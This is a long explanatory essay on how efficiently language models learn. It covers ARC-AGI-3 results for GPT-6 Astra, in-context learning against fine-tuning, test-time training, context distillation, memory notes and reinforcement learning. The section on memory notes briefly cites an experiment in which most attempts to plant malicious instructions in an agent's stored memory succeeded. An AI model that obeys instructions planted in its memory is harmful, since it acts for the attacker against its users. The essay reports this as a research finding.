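Critics have also questioned how OpenAI chose which result to publish. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI gave the score as 98.6% in a draft sent to journalists and 99.9% on the published page. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, attributed this and other changes in the figures to "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test with slightly different settings to find the best score. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, and OpenAI says it reports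 the best score at any effort, which may explain the change. Choosing the best of six results inflates the figure, but only slightly here, since the worst was 96.7%.

Memory and tools can also help much smaller models. ARC Prize (2026) reported that Tufa Labs led the open entries in its 2026 contest at the end of June. The team used a 27-billion-weight open model that writes and runs its own code as it plays, dropping the oldest messages when it runs out of room. They found that the model played worse with hand-designed tools than when it improvised. The team credited its gains to better underlying models and to giving the model images of the game.

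ARC Prize also tested Astra with a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it use code. In the maze game, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It then added programs to fight guards, predict where patrols would go, and compare its predictions with what happened. The people in San Francisco had no tools, not even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these runs as results for the model and its tools together.

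### Fewer actions than people

Astra, run at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

Leading language models tend to succeed or fail outright at the games, and once a model has worked out how a game operates, it usually needs about as many actions as a person does. But before launch, ARC Prize staff thought that a model might eventually solve the games but would need far more exploration than a person. Programs that rely on trying everything still need that extra exploration.

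Astra's notes give some idea of how it does this. In the game with the rotating parts, it recorded the current length of each part and which cell on the screen operated each control. It then wrote plans as short ordered lists, such as extending one part, retracting another and shortening the first again. ARC Prize found the notes more precise and compact than those of other models. Astra played the games after its training had ended, so it kept what it learned about them in its notes and retained reasoning, not in its weights.

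The comparison favors the model in some ways. The foundation paid people about $130 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they finished, and it asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game. This gave them good reason to work quickly but little reason to limit their moves, and pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker than thinking it through. Astra's score depended on how many moves it made, and thinking longer didn't lower it. Part of the 51.7% may therefore reflect these different incentives.

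The baseline for each level also favors people, because it includes only players who completed that level. On many games, this excludes a large share of the people who tried.

Astra was efficient in actions but not in cost. The run at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Sample efficiency doesn't include cost, but a system that uses hundreds of dollars' worth of reasoning between moves manages with little experience in a different way from a person who plays for eight minutes.

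### Learning the rules, or practicing beforehand?

Astra's result appears to contradict the claim that systems built around language models can't learn unfamiliar rules quickly. Astra played hidden games without being given the rules or goals, and it needed less interaction with them than most of the people who succeeded. Even its lower score, 62.7%, is far above what random moves could achieve. But the result is weak evidence about next-token prediction alone, because OpenAI credits both pretraining and reinforcement learning for Astra's abilities.

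The most serious doubt is that the games may have been more familiar to Astra than to people, which could have happened in two ways.

The games may have leaked. To test a commercial model, the foundation has to send the games to the company's servers, and it accepts that this creates a small risk. It had already tested earlier OpenAI models on the same 55 games. This could have helped Astra only if OpenAI kept those sessions and trained on them, and there is no evidence that it did. Testing Astra on the other 55 games, which the foundation reserves for its contest, would reduce this doubt.

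Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. A developer could generate huge numbers of small grid games and train a model on them without seeing the hidden ones. According to a Hacker News commenter replying to intenex, Chollet predicted in February 2026 that scores would "go up fast" if the big companies directly targeted the test, as he said they had done with ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI says in a footnote that it changed two settings in the harness to better match real-world use, and that these changes don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. The footnote doesn't disclose which games, if any, Astra practiced on in training.

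Astra's other results don't settle whether it is a much better learner in general. If it were, we might expect improvement almost everywhere. In OpenAI's tables, Astra scored 41.4% on a test of automating office work, up from Sol's 18.1%, and 64.6% on a test of scientific computing, up from 22.4%. But on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages many tests, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9. ARC-AGI-3 was therefore not the only test on which Astra improved substantially, but its gain there was far larger than most.

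Even if OpenAI did train Astra on many such games, Astra would still have had to work out the rules of each hidden game during play. Experiments with small networks, such as those of Raventós and colleagues, showed that training on enough varied tasks can produce a model that learns new tasks of the same kind. If Astra was trained this way, it would be quick at learning grid games but might not be quick at learning other kinds of task. It would also be much less efficient under Chollet's definition, because the practice games would count against it.

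The number of moves a model makes could help show whether it recognized a game from practice or learned it during play. The foundation's human data include an estimate of the fewest moves needed by someone who already understands a game, and the extra moves in a first attempt are those used to explore. A model that recognized the game would come close to the minimum from the start, while one that learned during play would use more moves to explore, particularly when a level introduced something new. Comparing Astra with the median player can't show which happened, since both would produce a low count.

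The games are also an easy setting for this kind of learning. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, nothing happens while the player thinks, and finishing a level confirms that the player was right. ARC Prize acknowledges that such closed worlds don't represent the complexity of the real one. A new employee may wait months to find out whether a decision was good, and may never be told what the goal was. Games that take people a few minutes also can't test Byrnes's argument about learning over years.

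Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, took much the same view on the day of the launch. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the system impressive and said the main unknown was how robustly it could model new environments. He expected it to do best on tasks whose answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended ones. He also felt vindicated, because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI systems need explicit symbolic models of the world, and Astra's notes looked to him like such models.

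### Chollet's forecast

Before scores rose, Chollet said that rapid improvement on these games would be real progress towards general intelligence. In the February post quoted on Hacker News, he expected the test to last "about one year". Astra, using the Provider Adapter, reached the top of the scale in less than half that time after the test's release.

He seems to have accepted the implication. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), drawing on a report by The Decoder, says that he described progress as twice as fast as he had predicted and now expects artificial general intelligence sooner. This account is second-hand and translated, and an earlier forecast doesn't show that he has changed his mind about what language models are. He could still hold, as he did after o3, that the larger system is responsible for the progress, not the text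 predictor inside it.

In a post on Astra that Chollet reviewed before publication, his foundation called the result meaningful progress towards generalization, but said it was not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI). Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as Constantin reports. The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and whether AI systems can improve themselves.

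## Can a model keep what it learned from a few examples?

Suppose that on Monday an editor pastes three corrected book blurbs into a language model's prompt. The model infers from them that the house style spells out numbers, bans exclamation marks and opens with the author's home town, and it writes the next ten blurbs correctly. On Tuesday the editor starts a new session and asks for another blurb without pasting in the examples. The model writes "12 thrilling stories!" because the examples are no longer in its prompt and Monday's session did not change its weights.

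### What ends with the session

Behrouz and colleagues compare language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones. Whether Monday's success counts as acquiring a skill depends partly on the definition. Chollet's formula has no term for how long a skill lasts, so judged on Monday alone, the model did very well with three examples. But he also counts material again each time a learner sees it without having absorbed it. If we treat a year of 250 working days as one course of training, the model needs 750 blurbs, three every morning, while a new colleague needs three in total.

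The editor could paste the blurbs in again, which works well for three blurbs but less well for a whole archive. *Select-TTT* (2026) notes that models use far less text than their advertised limits suggest. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, cite a study in which the benefit levelled off at about 20,000 tokens, even for models that accept 128,000. At 200 tokens a blurb, 20,000 tokens is about 100 blurbs.

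Pasting in examples of one skill also doesn't help a model learn the next. A human editor who has learned 99 house styles knows what to look for in the hundredth, but a model with frozen weights approaches the hundredth exactly as it approached the first, unless someone gives it lessons from the others. Xu and colleagues call this the "frozen novice" problem.

### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

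*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can use the same material quite differently depending on whether it is in the prompt or in the weights. So fine-tuning the model on the blurbs, though the obvious remedy, may not let it use them in the same way as when they are in the prompt.

"The Reversal Curse" describes fine-tuning GPT-3 on sets of 30 facts about fictitious celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with each fact worded 30 ways. GPT-3 then had to name the person from the description. It was right 96.7% of the time when the training sentences had put the description first, but 0.0% of the time when they had put the name first. In the second case, it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Enlarging the training set from 3,000 examples to 40,000 didn't help. Models had no trouble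 reversing a fact when it was in the prompt.

The training loss suggests why. When a sentence starts with the name, the loss includes the probability of the film title given "Daphne Barrington", but not the probability of "Daphne Barrington" given the title. In a prompt, the whole sentence comes before the question, so the model can use attention to find the title and retrieve the name.

GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given one of those parents, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This result is more tentative, because Berglund and colleagues couldn't see GPT-4's training data and OpenAI may have trained it not to discuss private individuals.

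Later work traced part of the problem to the training objective. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, a model trained to fill in missing passages, and 0% for Llama. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions. They argued that more ordinary text would not be enough, because most facts are rare and a rare fact may never appear in both orders.

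Researchers can fairly attribute this weakness to plain next-token prediction when a model learns by updating its weights, and they can reduce it by changing what the model predicts. Berglund and colleagues left open whether people have a milder form of it.

### A matched comparison

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two routes more broadly by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material either in its prompt or through 200 to 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. Most of the material used invented words, as in "femp are more dangerous than glon", so that the answers couldn't have come from the model's earlier training. For the largest sets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the documents overlapped and long prompts worsened the model's performance.

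| Material | Training set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious celebrities, asked in reverse | 3,600 examples | Prompt almost perfect; fine-tuning near zero |
| Invented comparisons, asked in reverse | 100 facts, 10 examples each | Prompt better, by a smaller margin |
| Invented syllogisms | 69 examples | Prompt much better; fine-tuning above chance |
| Facts about 110 invented categories | 2,200 short documents | Prompt moderately better overall |

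In the first test, the model chose among four names, so guessing would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model scored far lower because it always preferred names it had practised producing. In the last test, fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversed facts, perhaps because related facts gave the model another way to reach the answer. Neither route did well on categories that the material gave only one fact about.

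A house style is more like a procedure than a list of facts, and Lampinen and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on procedures. They invented a mock version of calculus in which you add the exponent to the coefficient, then add two to the exponent, so 3x⁴ becomes 7x⁶. With few examples, putting them in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning on them. Adding more examples to the prompt made little difference, but fine-tuning kept improving with more examples. The experiment was exploratory, but it suggests using the prompt for a few examples and fine-tuning for large collections.

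Models don't always learn better from the prompt than from fine-tuning. A smaller version of Gemini did better with fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which fine-tuning a small number of weights adapted models better than examples in the prompt did. Lampinen and colleagues tested only Gemini models, and none of the newer ones that reason at length.

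They put the material in a prompt, asked a model to write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the larger set worked as well as putting the material in the prompt, and in many cases better. The added text contained no new facts, but the model had used computation to spell out what the original text implied.

### Training on the examples in hand

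Test-time training, the method that did well in the 2024 ARC contest, also changes the weights, but only briefly. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, applied it to ARC puzzles in this way:

1. Take the puzzle's solved pairs, hide one, and make a practice question in which the other pairs are the examples. Repeat for each pair.
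2. Multiply the practice questions by changing the order of the examples, rotating or flipping the grids, and swapping colors.
3. Train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, on up to 250 of these questions, leaving the original weights alone.
4. Answer several rotated or flipped versions of the real question, turn the answers back, and take a vote.
5. Start again with a fresh adapter for the next puzzle.

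A puzzle with four solved pairs gives four practice questions, each using one pair as the question and the other three as examples. Those three examples can appear in six orders, which brings the total to 24 questions, and rotating or flipping the grids into all eight orientations brings it to 192.

This raised the accuracy of a model with a billion weights from 5% to 29% on 80 puzzles. When Akyürek and colleagues trained on the pairs one at a time, without other pairs as examples, the model solved 38% fewer puzzles. When they left out the rotations and other changes, it solved 55% fewer. A model with eight billion weights reached 53.0% on the full public validation set.

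These models learned from a handful of examples by updating their weights, which shouldn't happen if the strongest version of the critics' argument is right. But they also benefited from earlier fine-tuning on synthetic puzzles by Akyürek and colleagues, and from a person's knowledge that rotating a puzzle usually preserves its rule. The method also helped without such knowledge, though by less. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it raised accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8% with ten examples per task.

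*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) predicted that test-time training would become the main way for language models to improve on tasks outside their pretraining. Since then, models that reason at length before answering have taken over much of that role on ARC, and research on test-time training has moved towards long texts.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that keeps training on whatever it is reading. Its attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, the program makes one update:

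new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the prediction loss on the latest 1,000 tokens

The model has made 128 updates by the end of a 128,000-token text, and it retains what it read at the start only in compressed form.

Ordinary pretraining doesn't prepare a model to learn from later weight updates, because it minimises the loss of the current weights. Tandon and colleagues ran the updates during pretraining as well, and adjusted the initial weights to lower the loss measured during those updates. In a small test, a network prepared this way did almost as well as one with full attention, while updating without the preparation barely improved on a network with no memory of earlier tokens.

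That changes the first step of the critics' argument. Unlike the standard loss, this one depends on how quickly the weights learn, and it is still a next-token prediction loss. Models with three billion weights trained this way gained as much from longer texts as models with full attention did, and ran 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens. Tandon and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, but did not test whether they could learn an unfamiliar skill.

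According to *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026), newer methods can make such updates inside existing models. Behrouz and colleagues still class all of this as in-context learning, because the updates disappear with the text that produced them. The publisher's engineers could save Monday's updated weights, but they would then have to check that the changes hadn't damaged anything else.

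### Moving a prompt into the weights

Context distillation aims at permanence from the start. One copy of the model, the teacher, receives Monday's blurbs with each request. Another copy, the student, receives the request alone. Training then reduces, over many requests,

the difference between p(answer | blurbs and request) and p(answer | request)

where the first probability comes from the teacher and the second from the student. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) counts this as successful when the student behaves as if the prompt were still there. It warns that training on one request risks overfitting, so the engineers would need requests for cookbooks and memoirs as well as short stories. The editor, though, would still have supplied only three blurbs.

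*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) points out a drawback: each new prompt needs its own round of training, which takes too long for a live conversation. Its method instead trains a separate mapping in advance, which then converts a prompt directly into a form the model can use. This moves the computation to the earlier training, much as pretraining does for in-context learning.

*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to a model's own experience. The model extracts lessons from its past solutions, and training moves those lessons into its weights. If this worked reliably, a model's work one day would improve its work the next, without anyone writing a style guide.

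*When Context Returns* (2026) reports that showing a distilled model its original prompt again often makes it worse, even on questions it had been answering correctly without the prompt. A colleague who pasted in the style guide as a precaution might therefore make the blurbs worse. Training the model further to keep its answers with the prompt close to those it gives without it reduced the harm in 12 of 14 set-ups.

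### Losing old skills

Any lasting change to the weights can damage earlier skills, because different skills share weights. A model with two weights is enough to show how. Suppose its output is

(weight 1 × input 1) + (weight 2 × input 2)

and both weights are 1. It has learned its first task, which is to answer 2 when both inputs are 1. The second task is to answer 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Training on the second task alone changes only the first weight, since the second input is zero, and stops when that weight reaches 3. The model now answers 4 on the first task.

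The model could have learned both tasks, since weights of 3 and −1 solve them exactly, and training on a mixture of the two would find those weights. It forgets here because it trains on one task at a time, so a common remedy is to mix old examples with new ones. For a frontier model, that requires a representative sample of everything it can do, which is much harder to keep than three blurbs.

Another remedy is to store the changes for each task separately. Akyürek and colleagues gave each puzzle its own adapter, and when they trained one adapter for all the puzzles, the model solved 24% fewer. On BIG-Bench Hard, however, a shared adapter did better than separate ones, so tasks don't always interfere with each other. Tandon and colleagues added a second, fixed layer beside each layer that changes, to protect what the model learned in pretraining. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language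 Models* reports that its method damages unrelated abilities less than other distillation methods do.

Larger models may forget less. Huang and colleagues found this with rare skills, but they measured it during pretraining, not after years of updates to a finished model.

### Layers that change at different speeds

Behrouz and colleagues attribute the problem to models having only two update speeds. In a standard transformer, attention processes every new token but keeps nothing after the session, and the layers that store knowledge stop changing when training ends. They propose a chain of storage layers that update at different rates. One layer might update every 500 tokens, another every 8,000 and another every 100,000.

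When new material overwrites something in a fast layer, a slower layer may still hold it. The fast layers also take their starting values from slower training, so lost knowledge can return to them. In the house-style example, the fast layer would learn the ban on exclamation marks on Monday, and a slow layer would learn it only if it kept recurring.

Behrouz and colleagues tested this by adapting existing Llama 3 models and having them learn two languages, Kalamang and Manchu, from material supplied during use. An ordinary model translated reasonably well when it learned one language at a time. When it learned the two in sequence, its performance fell sharply, almost to its level from pretraining alone. A model with three added levels of memory nearly matched the ordinary model's one-language results after learning both.

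That is the kind of retention the editor wants, but learning two languages in succession is a modest test, and other researchers have yet to repeat it. Compression can also lose exact details, so a model that remembers the gist of a style guide may still get an ISBN wrong. In a separate test, Behrouz and colleagues trained models from scratch and hid a random identifier in 16,000 tokens of text. The ordinary transformer found it 40.8% of the time. Their design found it 42.4% of the time when it kept normal attention and 24.8% when it replaced attention with a compact memory.

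### Are good notes enough?

Most deployed systems save notes instead of updating the model's weights. After Monday's session, the software saves a note saying "spell out numbers, no exclamation marks, start with the home town". On Tuesday it retrieves the note and adds it to the prompt, and the editor notices no difference from a model that has learned.

Xu and colleagues argue that there is one. They compare such a system to someone who keeps a diary and benefits from a lesson only when a situation is similar enough to remind them to look it up. Someone who has absorbed the lesson can use it everywhere.

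They support this with a theorem about combinations. Suppose a house style covers 100 elements, such as prices, dates and headlines, and has a ruling for each pair, such as how to write a price in a headline. That makes 4,950 rulings. The model gets a pair right if its ruling is in the notes, and otherwise has some lower accuracy based on similar rulings. To reach a target accuracy, it needs at least

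rulings in the notes = (target − accuracy on missing pairs) ÷ (1 − accuracy on missing pairs) × number of pairs

If the model is right on 60% of the pairs missing from the notes and the target is 90% overall, the notes must contain three-quarters of all the rulings, or about 3,713. A suitable learner that stores the underlying rule in its weights may need far fewer examples if the rule is simple, because the number it needs depends on how complicated the rule is.

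The word "suitable" is important here because the theorem compares a limited reader of notes with a learner that is guaranteed to find the rule. Actual fine-tuning has no such guarantee. In tests by Lampinen and colleagues, models often generalized when the information was in the prompt but not when they were fine-tuned on it.

A note can also contain the rule itself. For example, the line "prices always appear in figures" covers every pair that involves a price. Xu and colleagues accept this, and also that a frozen model can work out new rules from its prompt. Longer prompts and better searching may bring the model with its notes to the target accuracy on missing pairs, at which point the theorem would no longer require any stored rulings.

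The cited experiments had mixed results. In a 2026 study by Yao and colleagues, agents that stored their reflections in weights did better than agents that stored them externally, and the advantage was larger on unfamiliar types of question. But a 2024 study by Ovadia and colleagues found retrieval particularly effective for adding facts, and Mosbach and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning and prompting generalized about equally well when the models and data matched.

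Notes have practical advantages that don't depend on this dispute. If the publisher decides to allow exclamation marks, the editor deletes a few words. Removing the same habit from the weights takes more training, and it is hard to check that the habit is gone. But notes can carry an attack from one session into the next. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which 98.2% of attempts to plant malicious instructions in an agent's memory succeeded. A poisoned note is still easier to find and remove than a poisoned weight. Xu and colleagues recommend notes as the default, with carefully checked weight updates for lessons that have to last.

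GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a frozen model with good memory can do well in short games. But while notes might let a model follow a house style indefinitely, they might not give it what an editor learns over a career, much of which she couldn't write down.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no such comparison on frontier models, and they propose a test that could provide one. An agent would work in one field for many sessions and encounter each concept only on its own. Researchers would then ask it to combine concepts in new ways. They would compare versions that keep raw notes, summarised rules, updated weights, or both notes and updated weights, all with the same examples and computing budget. If frozen models with notes consistently matched those with updated weights, the claim that they perform worse would fail in that field. The proposal also includes a round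 without the notes, but a frozen model would inevitably lose what the notes taught it, so only the round with notes is a useful test of the claim.

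## Does reinforcement learning change the answer?

The strongest systems of 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, get part of their ability from reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning only makes a model use what it learned from text more reliably, these systems' successes are still good evidence about what next-token prediction can do. If it adds abilities that the base model lacked, critics of next-token prediction can accept every recent success without giving up their argument.

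### One training step

A step of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards goes roughly like this:

1. The training program picks a problem with a known answer and has the model write several attempts, often eight.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program compares each reward with the average for that problem.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less probable.

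In GRPO, a widely used version, the size and direction of the adjustment depend on

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a proof by Davis and Recht that no algorithm in this family can make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer.

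Reinforcement learning is closer to next-token prediction than its name suggests. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) describes it as guess-and-check, in which the model learns to predict its own guesses, each weighted by its reward. But an attempt that may be thousands of tokens long gets only one reward, which doesn't show which step was wrong. Reinforcement learning therefore tends to need many attempts, and it isn't an obvious solution to slow learning.

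### Giving the base model more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether models trained this way can solve problems that their base models can't. A single attempt is a poor test, because a base model may be able to solve a problem but do so only once in fifty tries. They therefore used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it within k attempts is

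1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each of them 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first 60% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 5% to 30%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

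Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on one attempt in mathematics, programming and questions about images, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In one training run, first-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

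Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems it solved, and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning ability was still limited by that of their base models. Training a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, called distillation, did let it solve problems that its base model could not.

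A later, smaller-scale experiment had a similar result. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school problems that a model with 1.5 billion weights got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts at each. Short reinforcement learning runs mostly improved the format of its answers, though longer ones also modestly improved its reasoning.

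Prediction deserves a good deal of credit here, since the base model could already produce the solutions. But pass@256 is a generous standard, because it counts a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts is correct. A student who got one try right in 256, and couldn't tell which one, would hardly have the skill. Reinforcement learning makes the model solve such problems reliably, and most users wouldn't say a model can do a task without that reliability.

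### Why prediction leaves good methods unused

Tsilivis and colleagues showed how a model can learn a good method through prediction but seldom use it. They trained small transformers to determine whether a string of 50 binary digits contains an odd number of ones. A quarter of the training examples included a running answer after each digit, and the rest gave only the final answer. A network can easily learn to update a running answer, but learning to give the final answer directly is extremely hard.

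After nearly 13 million training sequences, a model that always chose the most probable next token was still guessing. Yet it had learned the long method. When it instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, it wrote out a correct running answer about a quarter of the time, as often as the training data did. The prediction loss favors this because it is lowest when the model's probabilities match the data, including the proportion of examples that use a poor method.

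A reward for correct answers changes the proportion. Short guesses are right half the time and long answers nearly always, so if training keeps only the correct attempts, the odds of a long answer double. If the share of long answers is p, the next round's share is

2p ÷ (1 + p)

A model that always chooses the most probable token switches to the long method once that method's share passes one-third. One round of reinforcement learning raises the share from 25% to 40%, and a share that starts at 1% takes six rounds to pass one-third. In the experiments, accuracy rose from chance to 100% after very little reinforcement learning, while further prediction training on the original mixture didn't help.

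They found something similar with a Llama model of 3 billion weights on school mathematics. When only 5% of the fine-tuning examples included the reasoning, the model trained by prediction alone stopped improving before it matched the accuracy of a model whose examples all included the reasoning. Reinforcement learning quickly brought it up to that accuracy.

Developers may therefore need fewer demonstrations of a rare skill than its frequency in text suggests, if the model has learned the few it saw and a checker can recognise success. But this argument assumes that the training data already contain correct demonstrations, so it explains how reinforcement learning draws out a method the model has already learned, not how it could invent a new one.

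### Training on one problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights on a single problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. They then tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 other problems.

| Problems used in training | Best score on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
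| One, about wind on a sail | 74.0% |
| One, too hard for the model | 45.0% |
| Two | 76.0% |
| 1,209 | 75.2% |
| 7,500 | 75.4% |

This training is very efficient in the number of problems it uses, but not in the number of attempts. At each step, the model made eight attempts at each of 128 copies of the problem, and it reached its best score after 1,860 steps, or about 1.9 million attempts at the same problem. By then its answers to that problem mixed correct working with gibberish in several languages, though its answers to test problems were still readable.

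The model can't have learned much mathematics from the sail problem. Before training, it could already do everything except reliably take the cube root at the end. It usually gave 12.7, which is more accurate than the official answer of 12.8 that training rewarded. Wang and colleagues also removed the reward and trained only for more varied output, which still raised the score to 63.4%. So about 27 of the 38 points gained could come without any information about which answers were right.

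Some of the improvement came from fixing the format of the model's answers. Before this training, the model responded to one test question by repeating the word "Highlight" and never gave an answer. A Llama model with 3 billion weights improved only from 40.8% to 45.8% after training on the sail problem, so the large gain depended on what the Qwen model already knew. These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can draw out an existing ability, but they do little to show that a model can learn a new one from a single example.

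### Evidence of new abilities

Critics of Yue and colleagues argue that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is already almost certain to solve it within 256. More training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions less varied and so hurt its performance on other problems. In the paper's experiment, increasing training from five passes through the problems to 20 raised first-attempt accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

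Training only on problems that the model had just failed eight times out of eight raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. Because there were no successes to reinforce, this training could only make wrong attempts less probable. After ordinary training, the model also solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, though it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. This second finding is weaker because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some problems would appear to become solvable by luck.

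Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, controlled everything their base model trained on to avoid uncertainty about what it already knew. They invented rules for rewriting strings of letters and pretrained a transformer on chains that applied one rule at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to one particular letter within 256 tokens. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter.

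The harder problems were too long to solve one rule at a time. On the 32 hardest, the base model never succeeded in 1,024 attempts, but the trained model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge rules, so if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", it could turn "bae" into "a" in one step. These merged steps began to become more common after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single-rule steps by about round 12,500.

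Fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts worked less well than GRPO. The fine-tuned model learned to copy every step of a successful attempt, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm, while GRPO also made steps that were common in failures less likely. Abdulsalam and colleagues report a similar result for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits.

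This is a convincing counterexample to the claim that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond what its base model could practically do. The new steps were still combinations of rules from pretraining, and whether they emerged depended on how pretraining had arranged those rules. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities in a similar way, by improving the small steps that make up a long solution. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. Although it can do every step, it will complete the whole solution only about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model will complete the solution about 12% of the time.

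So the distinction between adding an ability and drawing one out is partly a matter of scale. Other experiments suggest where the process stops:

- *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a model that had learned to chain two subproblems and, after reinforcement learning, could chain three to five. A model that knew the same subproblems but had never practiced chaining them didn't improve at all, although a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills it already had.
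- In *OMEGA* (2025), training improved separate mathematical skills, often to above 69%, but accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new kind of strategy.
- *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both first-attempt accuracy and pass@256, but only after a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond the model's limit. Some of the new ability may therefore have come from the teacher.

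Longer training may extend a model's abilities further. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that a project called ProRL kept expanding what a model could solve on some difficult coding tasks but reached a plateau on others. Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, so they don't show how much of a frontier model's ability comes from reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues themselves thought that larger training runs, and practice in which a model acts and sees the results over many turns, might produce reasoning that current methods don't.

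### Paying experts for each skill

If reinforcement learning needs some successes to start from, developers have to supply them when the base model has none. Patel sees this as the reason for the market in expert data. He claims that each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who produce examples, explain their reasoning and write the criteria for marking answers. His evidence includes job listings from the data companies Mercor and Surge, seeking people to turn old documents into polished Word files and lawyers to draft realistic merger papers. He says the industry already earns billions of dollars a year.

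Listings and revenue show how much data developers buy, not how much a model needs. A company in a hurry may buy more than the minimum. Some of the experts' work is checking answers, and human trainees also need someone to check theirs. Hundreds of experts may also cover hundreds of variations of a job, more than any one employee would learn.

The results with one problem and with rare demonstrations suggest that a model needs few new examples when it already has the method in some form. They are compatible with Patel's argument, which is mainly about skills that models lack. A direct test would take such a skill, vary the number of expert examples, and measure how well models and human trainees then perform it. Patel's essay reports no such test, so his figure of hundreds of experts is better read as a description of current practice than as an estimate of how efficiently models can learn.

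### Which jobs can slow learners do?

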